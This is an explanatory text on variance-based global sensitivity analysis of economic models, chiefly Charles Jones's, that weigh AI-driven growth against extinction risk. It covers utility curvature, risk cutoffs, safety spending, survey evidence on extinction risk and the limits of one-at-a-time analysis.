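# Variance-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of AI Growth-versus-Extinction Models

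## Models that weigh AI-driven growth against extinction

Some economists think advanced artificial intelligence could raise economic growth to several times its historical rate. Many AI researchers, including some at the leading companies, think the same technology could kill everyone. Growth-versus-extinction models compare the two possibilities by their effect on human welfare and calculate how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth.

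The acceptable risk of extinction in these models ranges from almost none to nearly any chance short of certainty. It depends on a few numbers that nobody knows well, such as the yearly chance of catastrophe and the value of extra income to people who are already rich. Global sensitivity analysis is a set of statistical methods in which an analyst gives each uncertain number in a model (an input) a range of values, varies all the inputs together, and measures how much of the variation in the model's answer (the output) comes from each. Variance-based methods measure this variation using variance, a standard statistical measure of spread.

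This section begins with two models by Stanford economist Charles Jones because both are small enough to solve by hand. They appeared in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), and a year later in the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). The models show how the answer to whether to stop AI changes with "parameters that we cannot precisely quantify", so Jones did not claim to settle the question.

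### Utility, hazard and the value of a year of life

Consumption, c, is the value of the goods and services a person uses in a year. Utility, u(c), measures how good that year is for the person. An extra thousand dollars benefits a poor person more than a rich one, so utility rises with consumption but at a falling rate.

Economists usually describe the bend in this curve with γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. "Constant relative risk aversion" (CRRA) means that γ is the same at every level of consumption. At γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount of utility. Someone with γ = 1 would be indifferent to a coin flip that doubles consumption on heads and halves it on tails. Someone with γ = 2 would refuse any coin flip that halves consumption on tails, however large the finite prize on heads.

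The refusal comes from a ceiling. Jones writes utility as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1,

where ū is a constant. At γ = 2 this becomes ū − 1/c. As consumption grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero and utility creeps up towards ū, which it never passes. The same happens for any γ above 1. At γ = 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption brings infinite utility.

The constant ū matters here because one of the options is death, which Jones assigns a utility of zero. Without a positive ū, a person with γ = 2 would have negative utility at every level of consumption and would be better off dead. In most economic problems ū makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to every option.

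To fix ū, Jones uses evidence on what people pay for safety. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption per person, is

v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c)),

where u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, this comes to $250,000 a year. Jones divides by consumption of about $40,000 per person and gets v ≈ 6.

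Both dollar figures have since changed. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts a life at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures per capita* (2026) gives $61,285 per person for 2025. The same division then gives 5.8, so 6 is still reasonable. But it is less solid than this agreement suggests, because consumption per person was already $55,870 in 2023, and using that figure with $10 million a life gives a v of only 4.5.

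Jones then resets ū for each γ so that v equals 6 today. With today's consumption as the unit (c = 1), the formula for v reduces to ū − 1/(γ−1) when γ is above 1, so ū is 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3. In the logarithmic case, ū is 6. All three utility curves therefore have the same value and slope at today's consumption, and differ only in how sharply they bend as consumption grows. At γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can't exceed 7. Doubling everyone's consumption raises it to 6.5, and doubling it again raises it to 6.75.

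Estimates of γ fall on both sides of the value at which the ceiling appears. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, pooled 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates. The corrected mean was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer values above 1 but warn that the whole approach is unexplored in this setting. Economists mostly estimate γ from how individuals spread consumption over time, and it isn't obvious that the same value determines how much extinction risk humanity should bear.

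Discounting reduces the weight given to future utility at a rate of ρ per year. The annual hazard, h, is the chance per year that AI causes extinction. If the hazard is constant, the probability of surviving T years is e^(−hT), so a 1% hazard implies a 9.5% probability of extinction within a decade.

Jones says the hazards in the paper, 1% and 2%, are "completely made up", but they are within the range of estimates that people in the field now give. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, or a little over 1% a year. Klainerman also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, which is a hazard of about 40% a year.

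### How long to run the AI

In Jones's simpler model, society has an AI that raises consumption at a rate g for as long as it runs. Running it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hT). The only decision is T. To keep the problem static, Jones supposes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors enjoy the higher consumption for good. Expected welfare is then

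e^(−hT) × u(c) × N/ρ, with c = c₀e^(gT),

for a population of N people who start from consumption c₀. N and ρ scale the whole expression up or down without affecting the best choice of T, so in this model the discount rate is irrelevant.

Now suppose the AI has been running for a while and society considers one more short stretch. Per year of running, the expected loss is h × u(c), the hazard times everything that survivors would have enjoyed. The gain is g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times what a unit of it is worth. It pays to continue while the gain exceeds the loss. Dividing both by c × u′(c) turns the comparison into one between g and h × v(c), and the stopping point c* satisfies

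v(c*) = g/h.

Jones calls g/h the AI benefit-cost ratio. When γ is 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption benefits them less. Society therefore runs the AI until a year of life is too valuable to risk, then switches it off.

Jones sets g at 10% a year, a deliberately generous assumption about AI, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years. With h = 1%, g/h is 10, so v has to rise from 6 to 10. In the logarithmic case, v(c) = 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4. Consumption therefore has to grow almost 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. At γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a 57% rise in consumption. At γ = 3, v rises with the square of consumption and reaches 10 even sooner.

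| γ | ū | Consumption at the stopping point, h = 1% (today = 1) | T*, h = 1% | Total extinction risk, h = 1% | T*, h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 54.6 | 40 years | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.57 | 4.5 years | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 years | 2% | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, a 55-fold rise in living standards is worth a one-in-three chance of human extinction. If the hazard doubles to h = 2%, the ratio g/h is 5, which is below today's v of 6, and the best course is never to switch the AI on.

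The last column is zero in every row because society starts the AI only if h is below today's g/v, which is 10%/6, or 1.67%. Jones sets v to 6 for every value of the curvature parameter γ, so this threshold is the same in each row. Only when h is below the threshold does γ affect how long the AI runs, which can vary from two years to forty. If v were 4.5, as the 2023 consumption figure implies, the threshold would be 2.2%, and a society with logarithmic utility and a hazard of 2% would run the AI for about five years.

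Averages also hide disagreement within a population. At γ = 2, a person with half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept a hazard of up to 4%, while a person with twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse anything above 0.8%. Jones concludes more generally that the poor have more reason than the rich to take the gamble, though they are unlikely to be the people who decide.

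### The highest risk worth accepting

Jones's richer model drops the choice of running time. Society either adopts the AI or does without it. Adoption carries a one-time extinction probability p, which takes effect immediately, and if humanity survives, consumption grows faster for ever and people may live longer as well. Welfare is the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive at each date. With a birth rate b, a death rate m and consumption growth g, the sum comes to

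U(g, m) = N₀ × [ ū/(ρ−b+m) + (c₀^(1−γ)/(1−γ)) / (ρ−b+m+(γ−1)g) ],

where N₀ is the initial population. The fraction with ū is the present value of living at the ceiling for ever, and the other fraction, which is negative when γ is above 1, subtracts the shortfall while consumption is still finite. Faster growth closes the shortfall sooner. It cannot touch the value of the ceiling.

Adoption is worthwhile if (1 − p) × U with AI exceeds U without it. The risk cutoff p*, the highest one-time extinction probability at which adoption still raises expected welfare, is therefore

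p* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

Jones assumes that, without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, and sets ρ − b at 1%. If γ = 2 and AI raises growth to 10%, welfare per person is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with it. Welfare is therefore about 5% higher with AI, even though consumption grows five times as fast forever. The ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it is 0.951, so p* is 4.9%.

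Jones repeats the calculation for three values of γ and two kinds of growth, 10% a year and a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. Mortality either stays at 1% or falls by half, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The lowest γ is 1.01, very close to logarithmic utility, because the formula only works for values above 1.

| γ | 10% growth, mortality unchanged | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality unchanged | Singularity, mortality halved |
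|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute where he is a senior fellow, Jones says that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity". That is nearly true in the lower two rows. At γ = 2, people today already have six sevenths of the utility that any amount of consumption could give them. Ordinary 2% growth would deliver half of the missing seventh, in present-value terms, so even infinite wealth is worth a risk of only one in fourteen. The remark is far from true in the top row, where a singularity raises the cutoff from 35% to 93%. With γ at 1 or below, the cutoff for a singularity is 100%, and a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds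 this "unappealing" and counts it in favour of γ above 1. That is a judgement about what a sensible answer looks like, and the corrected estimates from economics, which have a mean of 1, do not support it.

Resetting ū for each γ also matters more than it appears to. Growiec and Prettner ask almost the same question without that step. At a discount rate of 3% and AI growth of 30%, their planner tolerates a 45% chance of immediate extinction at γ = 1, 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% at γ = 2. These figures imply a starting consumption of about 47,000, where 1 is meant to be the subsistence minimum (the number looks like annual dollars). At that level, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption at γ = 1, about 430 at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2. Raising γ from 1 to 2 in their calculation therefore increases the curvature of utility and also multiplies the value of life several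 thousand times. Jones's cutoffs isolate the effect of curvature, so they fall only to 4.9% at γ = 2.

In Jones's table, halving the death rate has a surprisingly large effect, raising the cutoff from 4.9% to 29.0% at γ = 2, far more than infinite consumption does. Extra consumption adds little utility when utility is already near its ceiling, whereas each extra year of life adds nearly as much as a year can be worth. Extinction takes away years of the same kind, so mortality reductions are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units" as existential risk.

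Halving mortality from its current level lowers the rate at which future utility shrinks in the formula for U, ρ − b + m, from 2% to 1.5% a year. For a steady stream of utility, this raises the present value by a third, so a planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, to get it. This calculation does not depend on γ or v. If growth stays at 2% and the AI only halves mortality, Jones's equation gives cutoffs of 28.3%, 25.8% and 25.4% for the three values of γ. These cases are not in Jones's table, but the mortality effect alone accounts for most of the size of the cutoffs in its halved-mortality columns at γ = 2 and 3.

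The model holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths also mean a permanently faster-growing population. Jones answers this possible objection with an example in which the same number of people are born every year, each lives a fixed span, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a risk of up to 50% for it. This result doesn't depend on faster population growth, but it still depends on counting a larger population as a better outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without that premise in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people who already exist, nearly all of whom would otherwise die of other causes, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

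Both of Jones's models leave out things that might lower the cutoffs. They treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the risk of extinction is worse. Society in these models also cannot wait for safer AI or pay for it, though *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) adds safety spending. A lower discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality.

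### Many uncertain inputs at once

The ranking of the inputs in the table depends on the values of the other inputs. Replacing 10% growth with a singularity adds 58 percentage points to the cutoff at γ = 1.01 and about 2 points at γ = 2. At γ = 1.01, halving mortality adds 22 points if growth is 10% and under 2 points if there is a singularity. Similarly, in the simpler model, γ matters greatly at a hazard of 1% and not at all at 2%. Someone who is unsure about γ, growth, mortality and the hazard all at once therefore needs a measure of each input's importance that covers the whole range of the others.

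Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely the cutoffs are spread. The twelve cutoffs in the table have a mean of 34% and, as fractions, a variance of 0.096, which gives a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points. Fixing γ at 2 leaves four possible cutoffs with a variance of 0.014, while fixing it at 1.01 leaves a variance of 0.064. Dividing the variance among the inputs means averaging over such cases for each input in turn and accounting for the variation that arises only when inputs change together. The figures here give all twelve cases equal weight, so an analyst who thinks a singularity unlikely would get different ones.

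## Choosing the output and the ranges of the inputs

Calculating a variance for Jones's twelve cutoffs required two decisions: to use the risk cutoff as the output, and to give every combination of curvature, growth and mortality the same weight. Every global sensitivity analysis starts with decisions of this kind. They turn an economic model into a function

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_k),

where Y is the output, the Xs are the k uncertain inputs, and each input has a probability distribution.

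Jones's simpler model, for example, gives the best number of years to run the AI. Combining the stopping rule v(c*) = g/h with the formula for v gives, when γ is above 1,

T* = log[ ((γ−1)g/h + 1) / ((γ−1)v + 1) ] / ((γ−1)g),

or zero if h is above g/v. With logarithmic utility, T* is simply 1/h − v/g. An analyst can draw values of γ, g, h and v from their distributions thousands of times and work out T* for each draw. The results have a variance, and a sensitivity index is a share of it. The index therefore depends on the output and the distributions as much as on the model, so the analyst has to settle both first.

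### Five possible outputs

Growth-versus-extinction models can produce at least five outputs. The table describes how they behave in Jones's models.

| Output | Possible values | Variance | Inputs that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare | Any number | Can be infinite if utility has no ceiling | None |
| Years of AI use, T* | 0 upwards | Infinite if γ = 1 and h is uniform from zero | Discount rate |
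| Risk cutoff, p* | 0 to 1 | At most 0.25 | Extinction risk itself |
| Share of GDP spent on safety | 0 to 1 | At most 0.25 | Growth, except through the value of life |
| Adopt or stop | 0 or 1 | At most 0.25 | γ and the discount rate, in the simpler model |

Expected welfare is what the planner maximises, but it is a problematic output because utility has no natural unit. A forum post, *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, uses the standard result that shifting or scaling a utility function does not change decisions. Jones's models set the utility of death to zero, so only the scale is arbitrary. Jones measures consumption as a multiple of today's average, so today's utility is 6 at every γ. If Jones measured it in dollars, with today's average at 40,000, the same calibration would give a utility of 6 at γ = 1, 0.00015 at γ = 2 and about 0.000000004 at γ = 3. Decisions would stay the same,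 because a planner with a given γ only compares options at that γ, but the variance of welfare across values of γ would be very different.

Converting welfare into an equivalent amount of consumption gives it a unit, but sometimes no equivalent amount exists. At γ = 2, for example, utility cannot exceed 7, however high consumption is. Halving mortality raises the value of a steady utility of 6 by a third, as much as raising that utility to 8 would, so no amount of consumption can match it.

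Unbounded utility causes a worse problem. In Jones's richer model, welfare with AI is finite only if (1−γ)g is smaller than ρ − b + m, the rate at which future utility shrinks. Jones's calibration sets that rate at 2%, so growth of 10% requires a γ above 0.8. If an analyst draws γ uniformly between 0.8 and 3, every draw gives a finite welfare, but welfare grows in proportion to 1/(γ−0.8) as γ approaches 0.8. The mean and variance of welfare are therefore infinite, so no input's share of the variance is defined. A computer would still print an index, but its value would depend mostly on how close the nearest draw was to 0.8.

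The number of years of AI use can fail in the same way. At a hazard of 0.1%, a planner with γ = 2 runs the AI for 27 years, and a planner with logarithmic utility runs it for 940. If the hazard h is uniformly distributed between zero and 2%, the mean of 1/h is infinite.

The risk cutoff avoids both difficulties. It is one minus a ratio of two welfares at the same γ, so the unit cancels, and if AI makes welfare infinite the cutoff is 1. Its drawback is that the extinction risk is compared with the cutoff but is not an input to it, so we can't tell from its variance whether it would be more useful to learn γ or the chance of extinction.

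An adopt-or-stop indicator, equal to 1 if adoption is worthwhile and 0 if it isn't, includes the risk but discards a lot of information. In the simpler model, the curvature parameter γ affects how long society runs the AI but not whether it starts, so an analyst using this output would find that γ has no effect. Yes-or-no outputs also need some specialized methods.

### The safety-spending model

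The share of GDP to spend on making AI safer comes from Jones's 2025 model, which takes the development of AI as given. Jones put probability distributions on five of the model's inputs and ran 10 million simulations, which is the closest thing in this literature to a global sensitivity analysis.

Society has T years before the danger arrives and spends a share s of its income on safety throughout. At the end of the period, AI causes extinction with probability

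p(s) = (1−φ)p0 + φ × p0 × (1−ξ)^(sT).

Here p0 is the unmitigated risk, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and ξ is the share of the removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate. The exponent sT is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Jones writes the last term as an equivalent exponential. At the baseline values of p0 = 1%, φ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.5, spending one year's GDP cuts the risk to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and further spending cannot bring it below 0.5%.

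The benefit of survival is V, the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones divides $10 million by consumption of $56,000 and gets about 180. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when a ten-year period ends, so Jones scales V down to 135, and discounting by 1% a year reduces it to about 120. With income set to 1, society chooses s to maximise

u(1−s) + (1 − p(s)) × βV,

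where β = 0.99^T is the discount factor for the whole period.

To find out when the best s is zero, consider spending a first small share of income, ε. It costs ε of consumption. It also reduces the removable risk, φp0, by a fraction of about ε × T × ξ, if ξ is small. Survival is worth βV, so the benefit is ε × ξ × T × φp0βV. Jones calls φp0βV the willingness to pay, since it is what removing all the removable risk would be worth. The benefit is smaller than the cost, and society should spend nothing, when

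ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1.

At the baseline, willingness to pay is about 0.6 and the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. The left side would fall to 0.6 if φ or ξ were one-fifth as large, and to 0.3 if p0 were 0.1%. In either case, the best choice would be to spend nothing. The exact condition has −log(1−ξ) in place of ξ. The two terms are close when ξ is small, but at ξ = 0.99 the exact term is 4.6, so the approximation predicts zero spending too often.

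The factor of T in this condition looks like a mistake. A willingness to pay of 0.6 means that removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Jones's baseline solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP, which is more than twice what removing all that risk is worth. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones treats the income of the whole period as 1 when converting ξ, but counts V in single years of consumption. If both are measured in years, T cancels and the condition becomes ξ × willingness to pay < 1. The baseline value is then 0.3 (0.4 in the exact version), so society should spend nothing. Over Jones's input ranges, the exact version of the corrected condition gives zero spending in roughly 85% of cases, compared with 33% in the published simulations.

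At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is still worth $100,000 per person. The correction affects how much risk each dollar must remove for the spending to be worthwhile. Jones's slides from August 2025 keep the same equations and distributions. The final version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered.

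| Input | Baseline | Distribution | Main support for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated risk, p0 | 1% | Uniform, 0 to 2% | Expert surveys, though their medians are higher |
| Removable share, φ | 0.5 | Uniform, 0 to 1 | Convention |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | Uniform, 0 to 0.99 | Convention |
| Value of life, V | 180 | Uniform, 90 to 270 | Official $10 million figure; the width is convention |
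| Period length, T | 10 years | Uniform, 5 to 20 years | Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive |
| Utility curvature, γ | 2 | Fixed | Convention |
| Annual discount factor | 0.99 | Fixed | Convention |

Jones's simulations hold γ and the discount rate fixed, so they cannot show how much either one contributes to the variance. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the published equation gives a spending share of 18.0% at γ = 1 and 14.2% at γ = 3. That effect is modest, but the calculation holds V at 180, and in a world that AI has made much richer, V would differ for each γ. Increasing the period length, T, gives society more time to spend, but it also increases the discounting and leaves fewer years of life to save. Any sensitivity index for T would combine these effects.

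### Evidence on extinction risk and its timing

Jones calls the 0 to 2% range for unmitigated risk conservative and also tries 0 to 10%. Both look low compared with the best-known survey. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey mentions a 2024 round but lists its results as "coming soon".

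The survey's median of 5% doesn't show that Jones's range is wrong, because the survey question had no deadline and included outcomes short of extinction. Respondents presumably also expected somebody to work on safety, whereas p0 is the risk if nobody does. The missing deadline is a particular problem for models that need an annual hazard, because a 5% risk is a hazard of about 0.5% a year if spread over ten years and about 0.05% a year if spread over a century.

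Answers also depend on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk* asked the audience of a public event at Harvard a similar question before the event, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. Using that range would make extinction risk look like a well-measured input. But language models learn from much the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

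More recent surveys mostly ask about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counting as catastrophic. Extinction would meet either definition, so these figures give only a very loose upper bound on its probability.

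Even in a perfect survey, the disagreement among experts can differ from how uncertain each expert is. If half of a panel is sure that the risk is 1% and the other half is sure that it is 10%, the answers are widely spread even though every member is certain. Analysts who use this spread as an input distribution assume that each expert is equally likely to be right.

For the period length, Growiec and Prettner list published dates, from 2027 to 2047, for the arrival of AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. This range roughly fits Jones's 5 to 20 years if the danger arrives with the capability. The 2047 date, from the 2023 survey, depends heavily on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median moved by more than 69 years when respondents were asked about the full automation of labour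 instead of AI that can do most jobs as well as a typical person.

### Safety effectiveness and the value of life

Almost no evidence exists for φ and ξ, and Jones gives them nearly the widest ranges their definitions allow. The range for ξ, though wide, contains a strong assumption. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion. Spending that sum once would eliminate 0.7% of the removable risk at ξ = 0.5 and 4.5% at ξ = 0.99, the top of the range. Jones's distribution therefore gives no probability to the view that a few hundred billion dollars of well-chosen research could remove half the danger.

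It also isn't clear what the money would buy. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (slides dated 2023, though they discuss the 2025 paper), Lashkari (2023) points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. Safety spending and the speed of AI progress would then not be separate choices.

The range for V rests on firmer evidence, the official value of a life, but US agencies use that value for risks such as car crashes and pollution. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, used American spending on asteroid defence to estimate what governments pay to prevent extinction. About $3 billion bought a reduction of roughly 0.0012 percentage points in the chance that an asteroid would destroy a population of 340 million within ten years. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million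 that Jones uses after adjusting for age and well below the bottom of Jones's range. The estimate relies on Chevalier's guess that the programme halved the risk. It also measures what a government spent, which may be low because, as Chevalier suggests, voters find it hard to judge very small probabilities.

### Curvature, growth and discounting

Studies of the value of life also provide evidence about γ. Lashkari cites studies in which a 1% rise in income raises the value people place on their lives by between 0.5% and 1%. In Jones's utility function, this percentage equals γ + 1/v, so if v is 6, these estimates imply a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8. At γ = 2, someone with twice the average income would value their life more than four times as highly as the average person does, compared with at most twice as highly under the studies' estimates.

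This casts doubt on the usual assumption that utility has a ceiling. If γ is 0.8 or less, 10% growth makes welfare infinite in Jones's richer model and the risk cutoff is 100%. Growiec and Prettner treat unbounded utility as a counterfactual case. They may be right about a far richer world, since the studies compare people at today's incomes and can't show how quickly the benefits of consumption fade at 50 times those incomes. Still, fixing γ at 2 is a convention. Combining these studies with the estimates from economics and finance gives a range from about 0.3 to 7, with the critical value of 1 well inside it.

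For growth, history supports only the low end of the range, about 2% a year. Growiec and Prettner go well beyond Jones's 10% and expect 20% to 30%, on the theory that once machines can do all the work, output will grow as fast as computing hardware has. They assume that energy and other physical limits will not slow this growth. Analysts who vary growth and hazard usually also need to decide whether the two are linked. Jones thought in 2023 that AI seemed most likely to threaten humanity in the same cases where it could make people much richer, which is a reason not to draw growth and hazard independently.

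The discount rate is a different kind of input because the disagreement about it is partly moral. According to a summary of Jones's 2024 paper for non-economists, the American and British governments use rates of roughly 2% to 4%, while longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, generally prefer less than 1%. The value of future generations, which Jones sets to zero, raises the same issue. Counting one future generation as large as the present one would triple V to 540, twice the top of Jones's range, and raise baseline spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. An analyst can put a distribution on either input, but that input's share of the variance would then measure how much people's values differ, and better data on AI would do little to reduce that difference.

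## Changing one input at a time, and Morris screening

Once the output and input ranges are chosen, the simplest next step is to change one input, hold the others at baseline and see how far the output moves. Most modellers mean only this one-at-a-time analysis when they say "sensitivity analysis", according to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of research on valuing investments under uncertainty. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, examined highly cited papers from many disciplines and judged that 42% failed to explore the possible combinations of inputs properly.

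Changing one input at a time has advantages. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out that when only one input has changed, that input must be responsible for any change in the output, at least near the baseline. In an earlier version of their review, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) add that complicated models crash more often when many inputs move at once, and that modellers tend to trust their baseline. They also cite the econometrician Edward Leamer's explanation that modellers avoid varying everything together because it can produce an embarrassingly wide range of answers.

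### Single changes and joint draws

Jones tried both approaches on the 2025 model of safety spending. At the baseline, the best share of GDP to spend on safety is 15.8%. The table gives the best share after each single change from that baseline.

| Input (baseline) | Low value | Best share of GDP | High value | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated risk, p0 (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
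| Removable share, φ (0.5) | 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.8 | 20.8% |
| Effectiveness, ξ (0.5) | 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Value of life, V (180) | 90 | 8.3% | 270 | 20.2% |
| Period length, T (10 years) | 5 years | 16.9% | 20 years | 10.2% |

In Jones's 10 million simulations, which draw all five inputs at once, the average best share of GDP to spend on safety is 8.1%, about half the baseline figure, and the best share is zero in 33.1% of the draws. Changing one input at a time makes the argument for a large safety budget look more robust, because spending then stays above 5% of GDP in every case.

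Part of the gap exists because the inputs multiply each other. Spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness times the willingness to pay exceeds 1, and in Jones's approximation this product is 3 at the baseline. Halving one factor lowers the product to 1.5, so some spending is still worthwhile. Halving a second lowers it to 0.75, and no spending is worthwhile. The exact product starts higher, at 4.2, and halving both p0 and φ leaves it just above 1. Still, setting two inputs to the low values in Jones's table is usually enough to end all spending. Jones doesn't report these pairs, but the published equation gives the following results.

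| Inputs set to their low values together | Exact product | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| p0 and V | 1.06 | 0.6% |
| p0 and φ | 0.85 | 0 |
| φ and V | 0.85 | 0 |
| p0 and ξ | 0.68 | 0 |
| ξ and V | 0.68 | 0 |
| φ and ξ | 0.54 | 0 |

Setting φ to 0.2 leaves spending at 5.9% of GDP and setting ξ to 0.2 leaves it at 7.2%, but setting both to 0.2 brings it to zero. The single changes alone give no reason to expect this.

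The rest of the gap comes from the ranges. In the simulations, p0, φ and ξ can all fall to zero, well below the low values in the table of single changes. With everything else at the baseline, the best share is zero if p0 is under 0.24%, φ is under 0.12 or ξ is under 0.15, which covers 12%, 12% and 15% of their respective ranges. No value of V or T within Jones's ranges has this effect by itself. If the simulations had stayed between the low and high values in the table, only about 5% of the draws would have given zero. Most of the zeros therefore depend on values that Jones's single changes never reached. A more thorough one-at-a-time analysis would have found some of these zeros, but it could not have shown how common they are.

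The average is low for a similar reason. The baseline is at or near the middle of most of the ranges, but the product of the midpoints isn't typical. At the baseline, the risk that spending could remove, φ times p0, is 0.5%. When φ and p0 vary independently over their ranges, their product is below 0.5% in 60% of the draws.

The best share is below its baseline of 15.8% both when effectiveness, ξ, is 0.2, because the money achieves little, and when it is 0.8, because a smaller budget is enough. Analysts often present one-at-a-time results in a tornado diagram, which has a bar for each input running from the output at its low value to the output at its high value. The bar for ξ would run from 7.2% to 12.5% and leave out the baseline. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* lists this failure to show non-linear relationships as a limitation of tornado diagrams.

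Correcting the apparent mismatch of units in Jones's equation would reduce baseline spending to zero and make the single changes even less informative. None of the ten changes in the table would raise the product above 1, though ξ = 0.8 comes close at 0.98. In a one-at-a-time analysis, all five inputs would therefore appear to have no effect, even though spending would be positive in roughly 15% of the joint draws.

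### The choice of baseline

Even with two inputs, a one-at-a-time analysis can give opposite answers depending on the baseline. The table lists four values of T*, the best number of years to run the AI, from Jones's simpler model and uses each case in turn as the baseline.

| Baseline | T* | Change in T* from switching γ | Change in T* from switching h |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, h = 1% | 40 years | −35.5 years | −40 years |
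| γ = 2, h = 1% | 4.5 years | +35.5 years | −4.5 years |
| γ = 1, h = 2% | 0 | 0 | +40 years |
| γ = 2, h = 2% | 0 | 0 | +4.5 years |

An analyst who starts from γ = 2 and h = 1% would conclude that curvature matters about eight times as much as the hazard, but starting from h = 2% would lead to the conclusion that curvature doesn't matter at all. The analyst might then reasonably stop trying to measure curvature, which would be a mistake if there were any chance that the hazard was below the 1.67% threshold.

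The separate effects also don't sum to the joint effect. Starting from γ = 2 and h = 2%, switching γ adds nothing and switching h adds 4.5 years, but switching both adds 40 years. The other 35.5 years come from the interaction between γ and h, which no single change from that baseline can reveal. A variance-based index would average over all four cases instead of using one as the baseline.

### What the geometry proves

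Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a general geometric argument against one-at-a-time analysis. If every input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible combinations of two inputs fill a square, those of three fill a cube, and those of more fill a higher-dimensional cube. The baseline is at the centre. Changing one input moves the model straight towards the middle of a face, half a unit away, so it never gets near a corner. Every point the analysis tries therefore lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube.

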